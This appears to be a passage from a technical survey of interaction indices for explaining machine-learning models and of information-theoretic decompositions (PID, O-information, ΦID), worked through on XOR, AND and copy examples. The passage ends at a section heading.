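Dhamdhere and colleagues add an axiom that they call interaction distribution. When a coalition is larger than the maximum order k, its coefficient may go only to groups of exactly k players. In the equation above, this forces a = 0 and b = 1/3. The general rule is that a coalition of up to k players keeps its own coefficient, and a larger coalition's coefficient is split equally among its subsets of size k. At maximum order two,

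Shapley-Taylor(i, j) = the sum of m(S) / (|S|(|S| − 1)/2) over all S that contain both i and j,

where the divisor is the number of pairs in S. For XOR, each pair gets (1/2)/3 = 1/6 and each single bit gets 0.

This index is also the average second difference of i and j at the set of players who precede both in a random order, with no players fused. In the XOR example, the third bit precedes the other two in one third of the orders. The second difference is 1/2 in those orders and 0 in the others, so the index is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

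The Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at one point and leaves a remainder. The index uses differences at the empty coalition in place of derivatives. Each group below the maximum order gets its difference at the empty coalition, and the groups at the maximum order share the remainder.

Tsai and colleagues object that the lower-order scores leave out almost everything the model does. At maximum order two, the score of a single player is v(i) − v(∅), the effect of adding that player when all the others are absent. In an image classifier, this would be the effect of one patch when the analyst has replaced the rest of the picture. The objection is serious if such inputs are unlike anything in the training data, but less so if a blank input is a natural reference point.

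### k-SII

Bordt and von Luxburg keep SII for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones so that the total comes out right. They call the result n-Shapley values; other papers call it k-SII, where k is the maximum order. At order two, the pairs keep their SII scores, and each single player gets

φ(i) − half the sum of SII(i, j) over all other players j.

Half of each pair's score is thus subtracted from the single score of each of its two members. For XOR, each bit's single score becomes 1/6 − (1/4 + 1/4)/2 = −1/12, and the three pair scores and three single scores add up to 3 × 1/4 − 3 × 1/12 = 1/2.

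To go from order k − 1 to order k, the analyst gives each group of k players its SII score and then adjusts the score of every smaller group. For a group of s players, the analyst adds the sum of the SII scores of all groups of size k that contain it, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B(k − s). The Bernoulli numbers begin with B(0) = 1, B(1) = −1/2 and B(2) = 1/6. At order three, the XOR trio gets its SII score of 1/2, each pair changes to 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0, and each single bit changes to −1/12 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 0. The only nonzero score left is the trio's, which is its Möbius coefficient. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the scores always equal the Möbius coefficients when the order equals the number of players.

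The corrections at lower orders can produce odd scores for single features. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the function x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, where each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. A reader would expect each feature to score 1, and Shapley-Taylor gives that score, with c/3 for each pair. SII gives each pair c/2. For each feature, k-SII starts with the Shapley value and subtracts half the score of every pair that includes the feature, which leaves 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula). This score is negative when c is above 6, although each feature alone raises the output.

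### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value. It is the solution to a curve-fitting problem, in which the sum of the players' scores should come as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅) for every coalition S. Faith-Shap fits pairs and larger groups in the same way. At maximum order two, it approximates v(S) by v(∅), plus the scores of the single players in S, plus the scores of the pairs in S. The fit has to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. For all the others, it minimizes the sum of squared errors, with a weight for a coalition of s players proportional to

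(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Tsai and colleagues proved that no other fit of this kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency together.

The fit for XOR can be done by hand. With three players, coalitions of one and of two have equal weights. Each single bit gets a and each pair gets b. For the full coalition, 3a + 3b must equal 1/2, so b = 1/6 − a. The true value is 1/2 for both one bit and two bits. The fit gives 1/2 + a for one bit, an error of a, and 1/2 + 2a + b for two bits, an error of a + 1/6. The sum of squared errors is smallest when the two errors are equal and opposite, which gives a = −1/12 and b = 1/4.

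The fit is then 1/12 too low for every single bit and 1/12 too high for every pair. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single bits and 1/6 too high for pairs, so its total squared error is twice as large. The score of −1/12 for a single bit offsets part of the pair scores, which are too large for coalitions of two because they have to account for an effect that needs all three bits. A single bit does not lower the expected output by itself, since v(1) − v(∅) is zero.

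Tsai and colleagues consider faithfulness to the value function a more natural requirement than the recursive or the interaction-distribution axiom. It is still an additional requirement, and it includes a choice of squared error. If the errors for all coalitions have the same weight and no coalition must be fitted exactly, the solution is Faith-Banzhaf, a different index that doesn't satisfy efficiency.

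### How the indices compare

The scores below are for XOR at an input with output 1. At an input with output 0, every score has the opposite sign.

| Index | Maximum order | Each bit | Each pair | Trio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/6 | none | none | 1/2 |
| SII | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none | 5/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | none | 1/2 |
| k-SII | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |
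| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |
| SII | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the three efficient indices, a pair's score depends on the maximum order. With the same network and value function, each pair of bits has a clearly positive score at order two and a score of zero at order three. The positive score comes from the effect of all three bits together, which these indices must assign to smaller groups when the maximum order is two. SII pair scores are the same at every maximum order, but they combine the pair's own coefficient with parts of the coefficients of larger groups. A pair score is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states both the index and the maximum order.

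k-SII and Faith-Shap agree in this table only because there are three players. The next table shows how much of a coefficient m(S) = 1 goes to each pair in S and to each single member of S when the maximum order is two.

| Players in S | k-SII, pair | k-SII, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Shapley-Taylor, single | Faith-Shap, pair | Faith-Shap, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
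| 3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | −2/5 | 1/45 | 0 | 3/55 | −8/55 |

When an interaction with value 1 among ten players is divided among the single players and their 45 pairs, k-SII assigns the pairs a total of 5 and the single players a total of −4. Faith-Shap assigns them totals of about 2.5 and −1.5. Shapley-Taylor never needs negative values for the single players to offset an excess in the pairs.

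The indices also differ in which coalition sizes they emphasize. Let x be the probability that each player other than i and j is present. Tsai and colleagues show that the SII pair score is the expected second difference of i and j, averaged over x from 0 to 1 with equal weight. At maximum order two, Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − x), which emphasizes small coalitions, and Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which emphasizes middle-sized ones. For XOR, the expected second difference is x/2, so the SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4, as before.

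The choice of index can decide whether a game appears to have any interaction at all. In a majority vote among three components, any two suffice. At maximum order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each component 0 and each pair 1/3, so the vote looks like pure interaction. Faith-Shap and k-SII give each component 1/3 and each pair 0, so it looks additive. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider zero pair scores unreasonable for a majority vote, an objection they raise against SII, which also gives each pair 0. The zero is the average of the pair's two second differences, +1 and −1. At order three, the efficient indices agree, giving 1 for each pair and −2 for the trio.

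Tsai and colleagues give an example that favors Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap at order two gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 per person, because nobody can do the task alone, and +0.1 per pair. SII gives each pair exactly 0, because the first two people make the task possible, which produces a large positive second difference that cancels the friction in all the other coalitions.

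The example is persuasive evidence that SII and Shapley-Taylor can give little idea of what a typical pair does. But it also favors least-squares methods such as Faith-Shap, because a formula with only single and pair terms gives the payoff of every coalition except those of one person. The majority vote has no such formula, and there Faith-Shap's estimate for every coalition of one or two people is off by 1/3.

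All of these disagreements come from coefficients above the maximum order. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a sum of functions of at most k features each, then k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all return the Möbius coefficients. This holds for any data under marginal removal, but it requires independent features under conditional removal, because correlations create coefficients for interactions that aren't in the model's formula. An analyst can therefore raise the maximum order and check whether the lower-order scores change. They did this for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts income from census data, and found that the forest relied on interactions of very high order. For such a model, a good deal of what the order-two pair scores measure comes from interactions among three or more features.

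### Integrated Hessians

All the indices so far use only coalition values, where each feature is either present or absent. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced for neural networks, uses derivatives instead. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring single features. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline b to the input x along a straight line and adds up the effect of feature i on the way:

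IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) × the integral, for α from 0 to 1, of ∂f/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b).

This score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method to it a second time, to find how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × the double integral of αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j at b + αβ(x − b),

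with both α and β running from 0 to 1. A similar formula with an extra term gives Γ(i, i), the main effect of i. The interaction of a pair is Γ(i, j) + Γ(j, i), and all the scores together add up to f(x) − f(b).

Derivatives contain information that coalition values lack. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with the function x1^100 · x2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value splits the function's output equally between the two features, because the output is zero if either feature is missing. Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x1 and 1/101 to x2, in proportion to their exponents, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find more sensible.

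The same rule causes a problem for interactions because it assigns part of them to main effects. For the product x1 · x2 at (1,1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives the pair 1/2 and each feature a main effect of 1/4, even though neither feature does anything alone. For x1^100 · x2, the main effect of x1 receives 98% of the output and the pair only 2%. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that does not redistribute the coefficients of single features and pairs, and applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains.

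To compare Integrated Hessians with the other methods on XOR, we can code the bits as −1 and +1 and write the output as 1/2 + z1·z2·z3/2. With a baseline of 0 for each bit, every coalition has the same value as under marginal removal. Integrated Hessians then gives each pair 1/9 and each single bit 1/18, for a total of 1/2. But these scores depend on how the function behaves between the points −1, 0 and +1. Replacing z1 with z1³ leaves the output unchanged at those points, so the coalition values and any index based on them stay the same. But the Integrated Hessians score for bits 2 and 3 drops to 1/25, and the scores for the two pairs that contain bit 1 rise to 3/25.

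The method also requires second derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which consists of two straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist and every pair would score zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of similar shape, when they compute the scores. The network doesn't need retraining, but the scores then describe a slightly different network. Their version covers only pairs, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to larger groups.

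Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten features, where the target was a weighted sum of 20 pair interactions. They ranked the interactions by each method's scores, replaced the highest-ranked ones in the target with noise, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. For all five kinds of interaction, Integrated Hessians did as well as SII and Shapley-Taylor and better than the simpler methods they tried. The data contained no interactions among three or more features, so the test gives no evidence about how Integrated Hessians handles them. SII and Shapley-Taylor should also agree when there are no such interactions.

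### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, keep the second difference but calculate it in only two contexts. Their framework, Archipelago, detects interactions in one step and scores them in another. The detection step, ArchDetect, calculates the second difference of i and j once with all other features present and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the squares of the two results. The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of features, not exponentially.

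ArchDetect squares the second differences before averaging them, so positive and negative values do not cancel. In the majority vote, the second differences of +1 and −1 average to 0 under SII, but ArchDetect gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so a detection score cannot be used to distinguish substitutes from complements.

Because ArchDetect uses only two contexts, it can miss interactions that occur only in others. Suppose features 1 and 2 interact only if exactly one of features 3 and 4 is present, as in x1·x2·(x3 + x4 − 2·x3·x4). The second difference of 1 and 2 is zero both when 3 and 4 are absent and when both are present, so ArchDetect gives the pair 0, while SII gives it 1/3. Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They argue that input values rarely form a special combination with baseline values, since a blank token in a sentence has no meaning.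 This is plausible for text with blank tokens but less so for tabular data, where the baseline is often an ordinary value such as an average.

After ranking the pairs, the analyst keeps those above a threshold and merges any that overlap. For XOR with a baseline of 0, each pair has a detection score of (0 + 1/4)/2 = 1/8, and all three merge into one group. ArchAttribute then scores each group by setting its features to their input values and all other features to the baseline, and measuring the change in output from the full baseline. The group of three bits scores 1/2. Merging gives a short explanation with no overlapping groups, but it can't separate the two interactions in x1·x2 + x2·x3, because they share x2.

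ArchAttribute measures a group's total effect rather than the interaction within it. For the two keys to the same box, the group's score is v(12) − v(∅) = 1, while the second difference is −1. Tsang and colleagues defend this choice because they think readers expect a negative score for a negative phrase. In their example, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", ArchAttribute gives a negative score, while Integrated Hessians gives positive scores to pairs of the negative adjectives because each adds less negativity when another is present.

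They also compared the scores with human sentiment ratings of phrases in movie reviews. Among phrases in the top and bottom tenth of each method's scores, the correlation with the ratings was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.128 for Integrated Hessians and −0.018 for SII. But the people rated how positive or negative each whole phrase was, which is much closer to a group's total effect than to its departure from additivity. Janizek and colleagues call the comparison faulty for this reason. They proved that when a group does not interact with the features outside it, its ArchAttribute score is the Shapley value of the group treated as a single player.

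## Information measures of joint effects

The information measures use the recorded values of two or more sources, usually players, and most also use a target Y. All amounts below are in bits.

### Interaction information and co-information

The interaction information of two sources about a target is

II = I(X1, X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) − I(X2; Y).

By the chain rule, it also equals I(X1; Y | X2) − I(X1; Y), which is how much more (or less) information X1 provides about Y once X2 is known. With this sign convention, a positive value means that synergy exceeds redundancy. The value is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for XOR and −1 for the copy, where both sources equal the target bit. AND has the same values as OR (0.311 bits from each input, 0.811 from both and an interaction of +0.189) because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one gate into the other.

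Co-information is the same quantity up to its sign. The sign convention varies even within one research group, so readers have to check the formula in each paper. *Shared Information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2012) defines co-information so that positive values indicate synergy. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) subtracts in the opposite order, so positive values indicate redundancy.

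Y is the target in the formula, but the value is the same whichever of the three variables is the target. For AND, suppose X1 is the target and X2 and the output are the sources. Together they provide 0.5 bits about X1. The output alone provides 0.311 bits and X2 alone provides none, so subtracting these from the total again gives 0.189 bits.

With three sources, McGill's measure is the interaction information of the first two when the third is known, minus their interaction information when it is unknown. For the XOR of three bits, this is 1 − 0 = +1. For three sources that all equal the target, it is 0 − (−1) = +1. Because pure synergy and pure redundancy both score +1, the sign is simple to interpret only with two sources.

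### Total correlation and O-information

Total correlation is the sum of the entropies of all the variables minus their joint entropy:

TC = H(X1) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1, …, Xn).

Total correlation, the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, is never negative and is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It is 3 − 2 = 1 bit for two independent fair bits and their XOR, and 3 − 1 = 2 bits for three copies of one fair bit. Williams and Beer object that a single total does not show how the dependence is distributed among the variables.

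O-information addresses part of this objection by comparing total correlation with the dual total correlation (DTC), which is the joint entropy minus the sum of the uncertainties that each variable still has when all the others are known. O-information is TC − DTC. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does, so its sign is opposite to that of II. With three variables, it equals −II.

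| Variables | TC | DTC | O-information | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Three copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Three fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 3 | −2 | +1 |
| Four copies of one bit | 3 | 1 | +2 | +1 |

In the last two rows, O-information distinguishes the systems that interaction information does not. It still measures the balance between synergy and redundancy, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, so a value of zero can mean that a system has neither or equal amounts of both.

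Neither total correlation nor O-information treats any variable as the target. This suits questions about a group of neurons as a whole, but it can mislead when the question is what information the neurons provide about an output. For example, if two identical inputs have a total correlation of 1 bit, adding an unrelated output to the set leaves the total correlation at 1 bit.

### Partial information decomposition for two sources

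Partial information decomposition (PID) names a target and splits the information about it into four parts: redundancy R, the unique information U1 and U2 of each source, and synergy S. The parts have to satisfy

I(X1; Y) = R + U1,

I(X2; Y) = R + U2,

I(X1, X2; Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

The analyst can calculate the three mutual informations on the left from the recorded data. That leaves three equations with four unknowns, so the analyst must define one of the unknowns separately. Defining any one of them is enough, and most researchers define redundancy and get the rest by subtraction.

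Whichever definition is used, interaction information is S − R, and the conditional mutual information I(X1; Y | X2) is U1 + S. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, point out that this makes such scores ambiguous for choosing features. If learning X2 does not change how much X1 tells us about Y, X2 may be irrelevant, or redundancy and synergy may have cancelled.

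Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) give an example in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. The target consists of three independent fair bits, Z1, Z2 and Z3, and N is a fourth random bit. One source contains Z1, Z2 and the XOR of Z3 with N. The other contains Z2 and N. Z1 is unique to the first source, both sources contain Z2, and recovering Z3 requires both because the first source contains it only XORed with N. The decomposition therefore has one bit each of unique information, redundancy and synergy, and the interaction information is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

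If no part may be negative, the equations fully determine the decomposition for some systems. Redundancy cannot exceed the information in the weaker source, and it must be at least I(X1; Y) + I(X2; Y) − I(X1, X2; Y), or synergy would be negative. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) use these bounds in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. In XOR, each source alone provides no information, so redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1 bit. In the copy, both bounds equal 1, so redundancy is 1 bit and synergy is 0. In AND, however, redundancy can be between 0 and 0.311 bits, and synergy between 0.189 and 0.5 bits.

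### Three definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, compares the sources separately for each outcome of the target. The specific information that a source X provides about the outcome y is

I(Y = y; X) = the sum over x of p(x | y) log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)].

I_min takes the smallest specific information among the sources for each outcome and averages these minima over the outcomes. In AND, an output of 1 has probability 1/4, which rises to 1/2 when one input is known to be 1, so that input provides 1 bit of specific information. When the output is 0, a given input is 0 with probability 2/3, which makes the output certain, and 1 with probability 1/3, which makes the output less likely. The specific information is 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits. Both inputs provide the same amounts, so I_min is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. Neither input has unique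 information, and synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

R = min{I(X1; Y), I(X2; Y)}.

The weaker source then never has unique information. For AND the result is again 0.311 bits. MMI is easy to calculate and has some justification for jointly normal variables. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMI agrees with I_min and several other measures when there are two such sources and a single-valued target. Outside this setting, Riedl and Rosas recommend treating MMI as an upper bound on redundancy.

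Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay developed the third definition, which other researchers call BROJA after their initials. It starts from unique information. X1 has unique information about Y if there is some decision, with rewards that depend on Y, in which a person who sees X1 can earn more on average than a person who sees X2. Whether such a decision exists depends only on the joint distribution of each source with Y, not on how the two sources vary with each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require the amount of unique information to depend only on those two joint distributions.

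To calculate it, we consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the distribution of (X1, Y) and the distribution of (X2, Y), and we look for the one with the least information about the target:

S = I(X1, X2; Y) − the minimum over Q of I_Q(X1, X2; Y),

U1 = the minimum over Q of I_Q(X1; Y | X2).

The same Q achieves both minima. In AND, each input has the same joint distribution with the output, so we can choose a Q in which the two inputs are always equal. The second input then adds nothing, and the pair provides only 0.311 bits. Synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, and redundancy is 0.311 bits. In XOR, we can choose a Q in which all three bits are independent, so the pair provides 0 bits and synergy is 1 bit.

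The three definitions agree on these gates but differ on an example from Williams and Beer. The target has three equally likely outcomes. One source is on only for outcome 2, and the other is on only for outcome 1. Each source provides 0.918 bits about the target, and together they provide all 1.585 bits. Under I_min, the sources share 0.585 bits because each always rules out at least one of the three outcomes. Under MMI, all 0.918 bits are shared, although the sources identify different outcomes. Under BROJA, redundancy is 0.252 bits and synergy is zero.

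In the table below, the two-bit copy is the target Y = (X1, X2), where X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. Each cell lists redundancy, the unique information of each source, and synergy.

| System | I_min | MMI | BROJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Copy of one bit | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| AND | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 |
| Three outcomes | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.918, 0, 0.667 | 0.252, 0.667, 0 |
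| Two-bit copy | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The order of the results in the fourth row holds generally. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that BROJA gives the least redundancy and the least synergy of any continuous non-negative measure that depends only on the two source–target distributions, a class that includes I_min. MMI gives the largest redundancy that Williams and Beer's axioms permit. An analyst can therefore calculate BROJA and MMI to see how much a finding of synergy depends on the definition.

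### The two-bit copy

Researchers have disagreed about the two-bit copy since soon after PID appeared. Each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. But X1 determines only the first bit of the target, and X2 only the second. Liardi and colleagues trace this objection to Harder and colleagues, who argued that I_min measures whether the sources provide the same amount of information, not whether they provide the same information. The objection also applies to MMI.

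Harder and colleagues proposed the identity axiom: when the target is simply the pair (X1, X2), the redundancy of the sources should equal their mutual information, I(X1; X2). For independent bits this is zero. BROJA satisfies the axiom. The target determines both sources here, so the two source–target distributions permit only one Q, the true distribution. Synergy is then zero, and each source has 1 bit of unique information. (A table in *Quantifying unique information* prints 1 bit of synergy for this case, which contradicts a proposition proved in the same paper.)

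Those who see some redundancy in this example point out that we could rename the four outcomes A, B, C and D, and the probabilities would not show that the target is a pair. Suppose the true outcome is 00. Seeing X1 = 0 rules out 10 and 11, and seeing X2 = 0 rules out 01 and 11. Both sources rule out 11, so in a sense they share information even though they are independent.

The shared-exclusions measure uses this idea. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland et al., 2024) describes redundancy as the information gained by learning only that X1 = x1 or X2 = x2, without learning which. In the two-bit copy, this rules out one outcome in four and gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Redundancy can also be negative. For XOR, learning this lowers the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3, so redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each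 source then gets +0.585 bits of unique information, although on its own it is independent of the output, and synergy falls to 0.415 bits.

Independent sources can still have redundancy, even under the identity axiom. The inputs to AND are independent, but when both are 0, either one is enough to determine that the output is 0. BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy for AND. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) show in *Reconsidering unique information* that this redundancy disappears if the target is enlarged from the output to the output together with both inputs. The same change removes the 1 bit of synergy from XOR. Two inputs to a network can therefore have synergy with respect to one output neuron but none with respect to the whole layer, if the layer also preserves the inputs.

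Liardi and colleagues report criticism that BROJA overstates redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources. In the calculation for AND, for example, it replaces two independent inputs with two that are always equal. Critics also consider its decision problems too restrictive. BROJA covers only two sources at a time, although each source may be a group of variables.

### The lattice for three sources

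With three sources, information can be available in more ways than with two. Suppose X1 copies the target bit, while X2 and X3 are random bits whose XOR is the target. We can get the bit from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together, so it is redundant between a single source and a synergistic pair. Williams and Beer write this part of the information as {1}{23}.

Each part corresponds to a list of groups of sources, and any group on the list is enough to obtain that part of the information. A list never includes both a group and a larger group that contains it, since the larger one would add nothing. With three sources, this gives 18 parts.

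| Form | Number of parts | Where the information is available |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | from each source alone |
| {1}{2} | 3 | from either of two sources alone, but not from the other one alone |
| {1}{23} | 3 | from one source alone, or from the other two together |
| {1} | 3 | from one source alone, and not from the other two together |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | from any two sources together, but from none alone |
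| {12}{13} | 3 | from either of two pairs, but not from the remaining pair |
| {12} | 3 | from one pair only |
| {123} | 1 | only from all three together |

These lists form a lattice, an ordering in which one list lies below another if every group in the higher list contains some group from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}, which lies below {12}. The redundancy of a list includes the information that belongs to that list alone and the information that belongs to each list below it. To separate these parts, we start at the bottom with {1}{2}{3} and work upwards, subtracting the parts of all lower lists from each list's redundancy.

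With three sources, the decomposition has 18 unknown parts but only seven mutual informations to constrain them, so the choice of redundancy measure matters even more than with two sources. Four sources give 166 parts and five give 7,579. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources and describe common shortcuts, such as decomposing every pair or triple separately.

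### The conflict between identity and non-negativity

Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that, for three sources, any decomposition on this lattice that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom must give some part a negative value. In their example, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is their XOR, and the target is all three bits, Y = (X1, X2, X3). Any two of the bits determine the third, so Y contains 2 bits of information.

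Knowing Y is the same as knowing any two of the sources. The identity axiom therefore sets the redundancy of each pair of sources to their mutual information, which is zero. The pair (X2, X3) determines X1, so its mutual information with X1 is 1 bit, and the identity axiom for groups makes the part {1}{23} equal to 1 bit. The same holds for {2}{13} and {3}{12}. These three parts total 3 bits, but the whole target has only 2, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower.

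Matthias and colleagues found a shorter argument with weaker assumptions. Each source provides 1 bit about Y, but the three together provide only 2 bits, so if no part is negative, at least two sources must share information. But every pair of sources is independent, and the identity axiom requires two independent sources to share no information about a target that consists of the two of them. This proof needs the axiom only for independent single sources and applies to any number of sources from three upwards. They also state the assumption, implicit in the original proof, that renaming a variable's outcomes leaves the parts unchanged.

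BROJA satisfies the identity axiom, so it has no extension to three sources on this lattice that keeps every part non-negative. I_min avoids the contradiction by violating the axiom. In this example it assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3}, the information shared by all three sources, and 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}. The parts add up to 2 bits, but the shared bit is hard to interpret because every pair of sources is independent.

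A second result by Matthias and colleagues applies even to two sources and does not involve the identity axiom. The result concerns three properties of mutual information: it is never negative, renaming outcomes does not change it, and it obeys a chain rule. If redundancy obeyed the chain rule, the redundancy about a target with two components would equal the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other given the first.

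Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target be the pair (X1, Z). If we begin with X1, the sources X1 and X2 share no information about it, because X2 is independent of X1. Once X1 is known, the source X1 provides no further information about Z, so the total redundancy is 0. If we begin with Z, neither source alone provides any information about it, but once Z is known, either source determines X1, so the total is 1 bit. The two orders give different totals for the same target, so no measure can have all three properties, though any two are possible together. I_min does not satisfy the chain rule, and the shared-exclusions measure can be negative.

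### Proposed ways out

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus among researchers. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, since a source can make the true outcome look less likely. This is reasonable for a single observation, but it makes averages harder to interpret, as with the negative redundancy of XOR. Others reject the identity axiom, arguing that independent sources can rule out the same outcomes.

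Chicharro proposed giving up the invariance under renaming instead. A target made of two copied bits is then treated differently from one with four unrelated labels, even if the probabilities are identical. This fits the intuition about the two-bit copy, but the analyst has to specify which components of the target are meaningful, and these are often unclear for a hidden layer of a network.

Kolchinsky questioned the rule that derives synergy from redundancy by adding and subtracting overlapping amounts, and proposed defining the union of the sources' information separately and obtaining synergy from that. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also identifies the adding-up rule as a problem. It uses Rauh's example, in which three parts of 1 bit each exceed a total of 2 bits, and proposes a different rule for systems of three variables. *The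 Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) goes further and concludes that the adding-up rule is incompatible with synergy in systems of several sources.

That conclusion is too strong, because the three 1-bit parts are a contradiction only if no other part may be negative. Parts calculated by subtraction on the lattice always add up to the total, since the last part is whatever remains. Liardi and colleagues found that a published proof also needed non-negativity but did not list it as an assumption.

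*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) decomposes information without the redundancy lattice. It uses a generalization of the Shapley value to assign each subset of the sources a share of the information. These shares are never negative and satisfy an analogue of the identity axiom for any number of sources. Because the method has no terms for redundancy, it cannot show, for example, whether two components hold backup copies of the same information.

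### Integrated information decomposition

Ordinary PID separates the sources but treats the target as one object. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) separates both sides. It applies to two time series, with their present values as sources and their values at a later step as targets. The total is the information that the present pair provides about the future pair,

I(X1(t), X2(t); X1(t+1), X2(t+1)).

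Information can be redundant, unique to X1, unique to X2 or synergistic in the present, and it can take any of these four forms in the future, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. In each of the following systems, the present provides 1 bit of information about the future, and any bits the description does not specify are random.

| System | Form now | Form at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both series hold the same bit and keep it | redundant | redundant |
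| X2 takes the last value of X1 | unique to X1 | unique to X2 |
| X1 becomes the XOR of the last two values | synergistic | unique to X1 |
| Both values change at random, but their XOR stays the same | synergistic | synergistic |

Ordinary PID with the joint future as its target gives 1 bit of synergy in both of the last two systems. ΦID distinguishes the system where that bit ends up in a single series from the one where only the two series together ever carry it.

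Sixteen unknowns require sixteen equations. Nine come from mutual informations between X1, X2 or both in the present and X1, X2 or both in the future. A PID redundancy measure supplies six more, three with present values as sources and future values as targets, and three with these roles reversed. The last equation requires a new definition of the information that is redundant at both times. Under MMI, this redundant information is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one present value and one future value.

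ΦID has the same problems as the redundancy measure it uses. If two independent random bits, X1 and X2, keep their values, each perfectly predicts its own future, so the natural answer is 1 bit that stays unique to X1 and 1 bit that stays unique to X2. But the joint future is a two-bit copy of the present, and MMI counts 1 bit of redundancy about it. Solving the sixteen equations with MMI gives 2 bits that stay synergistic and four other parts of −1 bit each. If we set the redundancy about the joint future to zero, and do the same in the reversed direction, we get the natural answer.

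Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler test for emergence, which checks whether two components have positive synergy about their joint future. This test has the same difficulty, because with MMI the two unrelated bits have 1 bit of this synergy. Researchers have also applied ΦID with MMI to attention heads in language models, treating successive tokens as time steps.

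## Where the two families are the same calculation

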